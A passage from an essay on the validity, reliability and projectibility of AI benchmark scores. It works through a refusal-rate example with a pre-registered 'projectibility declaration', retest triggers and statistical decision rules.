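Reynolds (2025) gives a similar example of a model that scores well on retrieval tasks while connected to a database but often invents answers when it isn't. He says the score measured the database, not the model. A company that always keeps the database connected could still reasonably use that score to predict how its product will perform.

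In his later work on benchmarks, Reynolds separates four roles for a score. As a description, it describes what happened in the test and requires little beyond accurate scoring and calculation. As a measure of a capability, it requires evidence about content, processes and relations to other variables. As a predictor, its predictions must hold on new cases of the kind the claim covers. As an input to a decision, it also requires a defensible link to the consequences. He says evaluators commonly validate one role and then write as though they had validated the others too.

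Validity still matters for prediction. The developer who knows only that variant B's score has predicted well so far can't tell when it will stop doing so. If she knew that the model reacts to alarming words, she would expect the score to predict less well for politely worded requests.

She also can't conclude that the model will recognize harm in new requests, because she lacks good reason to think that it recognized harm in the old ones. Variant B can therefore support a projection about refusals, but not one about recognition.

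### Measuring something that doesn't travel

A valid result can fail to project to new conditions because the instrument stops working there. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature in a living room, but it is useless in a Siberian cold spell because mercury freezes at about −39°C. A valid result can also fail to project because the thing measured changes. For example, ARC-AGI-3 scores changed greatly when the same model ran in a different harness.

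In variant C, the model may really refuse only 61% of harmful requests in the new family, or the judge may fail to recognize refusals written in a different style. If people mark the same responses and also find 61%, the judge's errors don't explain the low rate. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because with 100 independent requests the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 70%.

A third possible explanation, which would also count against validity, is that the model never recognized harm, even on the tested templates, and relied on some other cue that happened to separate those harmful requests from their lookalikes. The developer could test this by removing possible cues from the original requests one at a time. If refusals collapsed there too, variant C would be a case of variant B that was harder to detect.

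But the failure in the new family doesn't prove this. A driver who skids on ice may still be competent on dry roads. In their survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban assess evidence claim by claim because one study may give strong evidence that an intervention worked but weak evidence that it would work on other models.

### Which separations are logical?

Some of these separations follow from the definitions. A test can make the same mistake every time, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified did, so reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Construct validity, as defined here, concerns only the setting tested, so it doesn't guarantee anything about other settings. Under Kane's broader definition, variant C would count as a failure of validity, and this second separation would disappear even though the facts were the same.

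Control is logically separate too, since a model's present responses don't settle what people and software would do after a failure.

Other combinations are impossible. A score with zero reliability and random errors can't rank models by any property, however well the designer chose the questions. A process that relies entirely on random readings can't control anything either.

Variant A's judge has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the developer wants to notice if the refusal rate falls from 90% to 80%, and investigates whenever a single run scores below 85%. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, she would miss about 16% of such falls and investigate about 16% of runs when the rate hadn't fallen. If she used the average of four runs, both figures would drop to about 2%. The table lists variant A as lacking only reliability, but its control is also weak unless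 she averages.

Faults also tend to occur together for practical reasons. A model that reacts to alarming words will often fail on new wordings, as the AdvBench requests suggested, so variant B will often look like variant C too. This isn't logically necessary, since the projection to future requests could hold indefinitely if they were all blunt.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested language models with checks from stated-preference economics, which studies how people say they would value things. The oldest models failed the most basic theoretical check, which made the remaining checks pointless. The newest models passed every theoretical check that the study could score, but they differed on how large the values should be and how much they should depend on income. Even passing all the theoretical checks wouldn't be enough to establish validity, since the models may have learned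 from the economics literature which answers pass.

The developer shouldn't combine the four properties into one score. If she gave variants A to D three marks out of four each, a buyer couldn't tell which fault each one had. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating systems whose actions affect what they encounter next, recommends keeping independent claims apart and sometimes refusing to give a score. Multiplying scores for the properties, as the formula in *Measurement Without Validity* does for the stages of a test, wouldn't help either, because faults in the four properties aren't independent.

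### One claim written as a declaration

Reynolds proposes that evaluators complete a 13-field "projectibility declaration" before they open the final held-out set. Suppose variant C's developer has retrained her model and now wants to claim that it refuses harmful requests from new template families when it runs inside a tutoring product. The main entries might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
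|---|---|
| Source | One named build, with the product's settings and instructions, answered 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless lookalikes. The scores are averages over ten runs |
| Target | The same build and settings, during the coming school term, answering single English messages from new template families that outside writers create by a written rule |
| Defeaters | Gentler wording, a fictional frame, a subject missing from the safety training, and a judge that misreads replies to new kinds of request |
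| Held-out unit | A whole family. The test uses 30 families, each with 20 harmful requests and 20 lookalikes, and the developer sees none of them beforehand |
| Decision rule | Supported if the lower 95% bound on refusals of harmful requests is above 90% and the upper 95% bound on refusals of lookalikes is below 10%. Defeated if the evidence puts either rate on the wrong side of its limit with the same confidence. Otherwise unresolved |
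| Retest trigger | A new build, new instructions, a new judge, a published wording that gets through, or the end of the term |

The source and target entries include several of Reynolds's other fields, such as the object tested, the conditions and the period. He also asks how the claim connects to neighbouring claims, which matters if a school wants to use the claim in a larger argument about safety. The entries exclude long conversations and attackers who study the model, so the claim doesn't cover either.

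The sample size is the number of held-out units, which here are families. Suppose the model refuses an average of 94% of harmful requests per family, with a standard deviation of 8 points between families. With 30 families, the one-sided lower bound is about 91.5%, so this part of the claim passes. With ten families and the same average and spread, the bound is about 89.4%, and the claim is unresolved. As with templates, writing more requests for each family would barely help.

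Reynolds also wants the declaration to state who can produce each piece of evidence. The developer knows when the build changes, and the school knows what its pupils ask. If the school buys access under an undated model name, it can't retest "after every new build" unless the developer tells it about each one. The two newest models in *Validity Without Ground Truth* were available only under undated names, so anyone who repeats the study later may reach a different model without knowing it.

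### What the declaration omits about control

A retest trigger specifies when somebody should retest but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Reynolds acknowledges that his framework allows a claim to be reopened when a system changes but doesn't model how feedback works. Variant D's developer could complete every field, including the trigger, and still release the weaker successor because nobody was responsible for the retest.

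A retest can serve as the sensor only if somebody runs it. The developer needs to specify who runs it, how small a fall in score it can detect, who must act on a bad result, what they can do, and how long they may take. Expert testers noticed a problem with the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI still released it, so assigning somebody to watch for problems wouldn't have been enough.

Her addition might say that an engineer will test every build before release, averaging enough runs to detect a 5-point fall, and that a failed test will block the release until a named manager has reviewed the repair. It might also require the team to restore the previous build within 24 hours if the rate falls below 90% after release. She would still need to try the process on a weakened build to find out whether it works.

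### Narrowed claims and completed forms

A developer can make a failed claim hold by narrowing it. Suppose the model refuses 94% of harmful requests in 24 of the 30 new families but only 50% in the other six, all of which use fictional frames. The average refusal rate across all 30 is about 85%, and the claim fails. If she limits the claim to requests without fictional frames, the average in the remaining families is 94%.

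The narrower claim may well be true, and a school might find it useful, but any claim narrowed after a failure needs a fresh test, in this case on new families without fictional frames. Repeated narrowing can also let a false claim pass. If she tried ten narrower claims that were all false, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. She should therefore disclose the claims that failed.

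A narrow claim that passes a fresh test may still be too narrow to be useful. Reynolds has evaluators state a "minimum useful reach" for each claim in advance, in the register he designed for his safety benchmark. If the school needs a tutor that can discuss novels, it could declare beforehand that a claim excluding fiction is no use to it. The developer could still publish the narrower claim, but she couldn't present it as what the school asked for.

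A completed form can also make a bad argument look rigorous. The developer could list the day of the week and the colour of the chat window as defeaters, test both carefully and report that neither undermined her claim. Reynolds says that evaluators can fill in every field while relying on a poor reference standard or evidence that is too weak. He thinks machines could help fill in and compare records, but that people who know the subject should choose the plausible defeaters. A reader should therefore check first which defeaters are missing.

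Writing a decision rule in advance doesn't make it a good rule either. In an earlier version of his register, Reynolds required the lower 95% bound on certain effects to exceed 0.20. He withdrew the requirement before collecting any data, because it would mostly let through estimates that were too high. If the true effect were 0.25 and the standard error 0.05, an estimate would have to reach about 0.30 to pass, so every passing estimate would exaggerate the effect.

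The developer's 90% rule can have the same problem. When the true refusal rate is only slightly above 90%, a result will meet the rule mainly when luck has raised the measured rate. She can still use the rule to decide whether to make the claim, but a school shouldn't expect to see exactly the measured rate in use.
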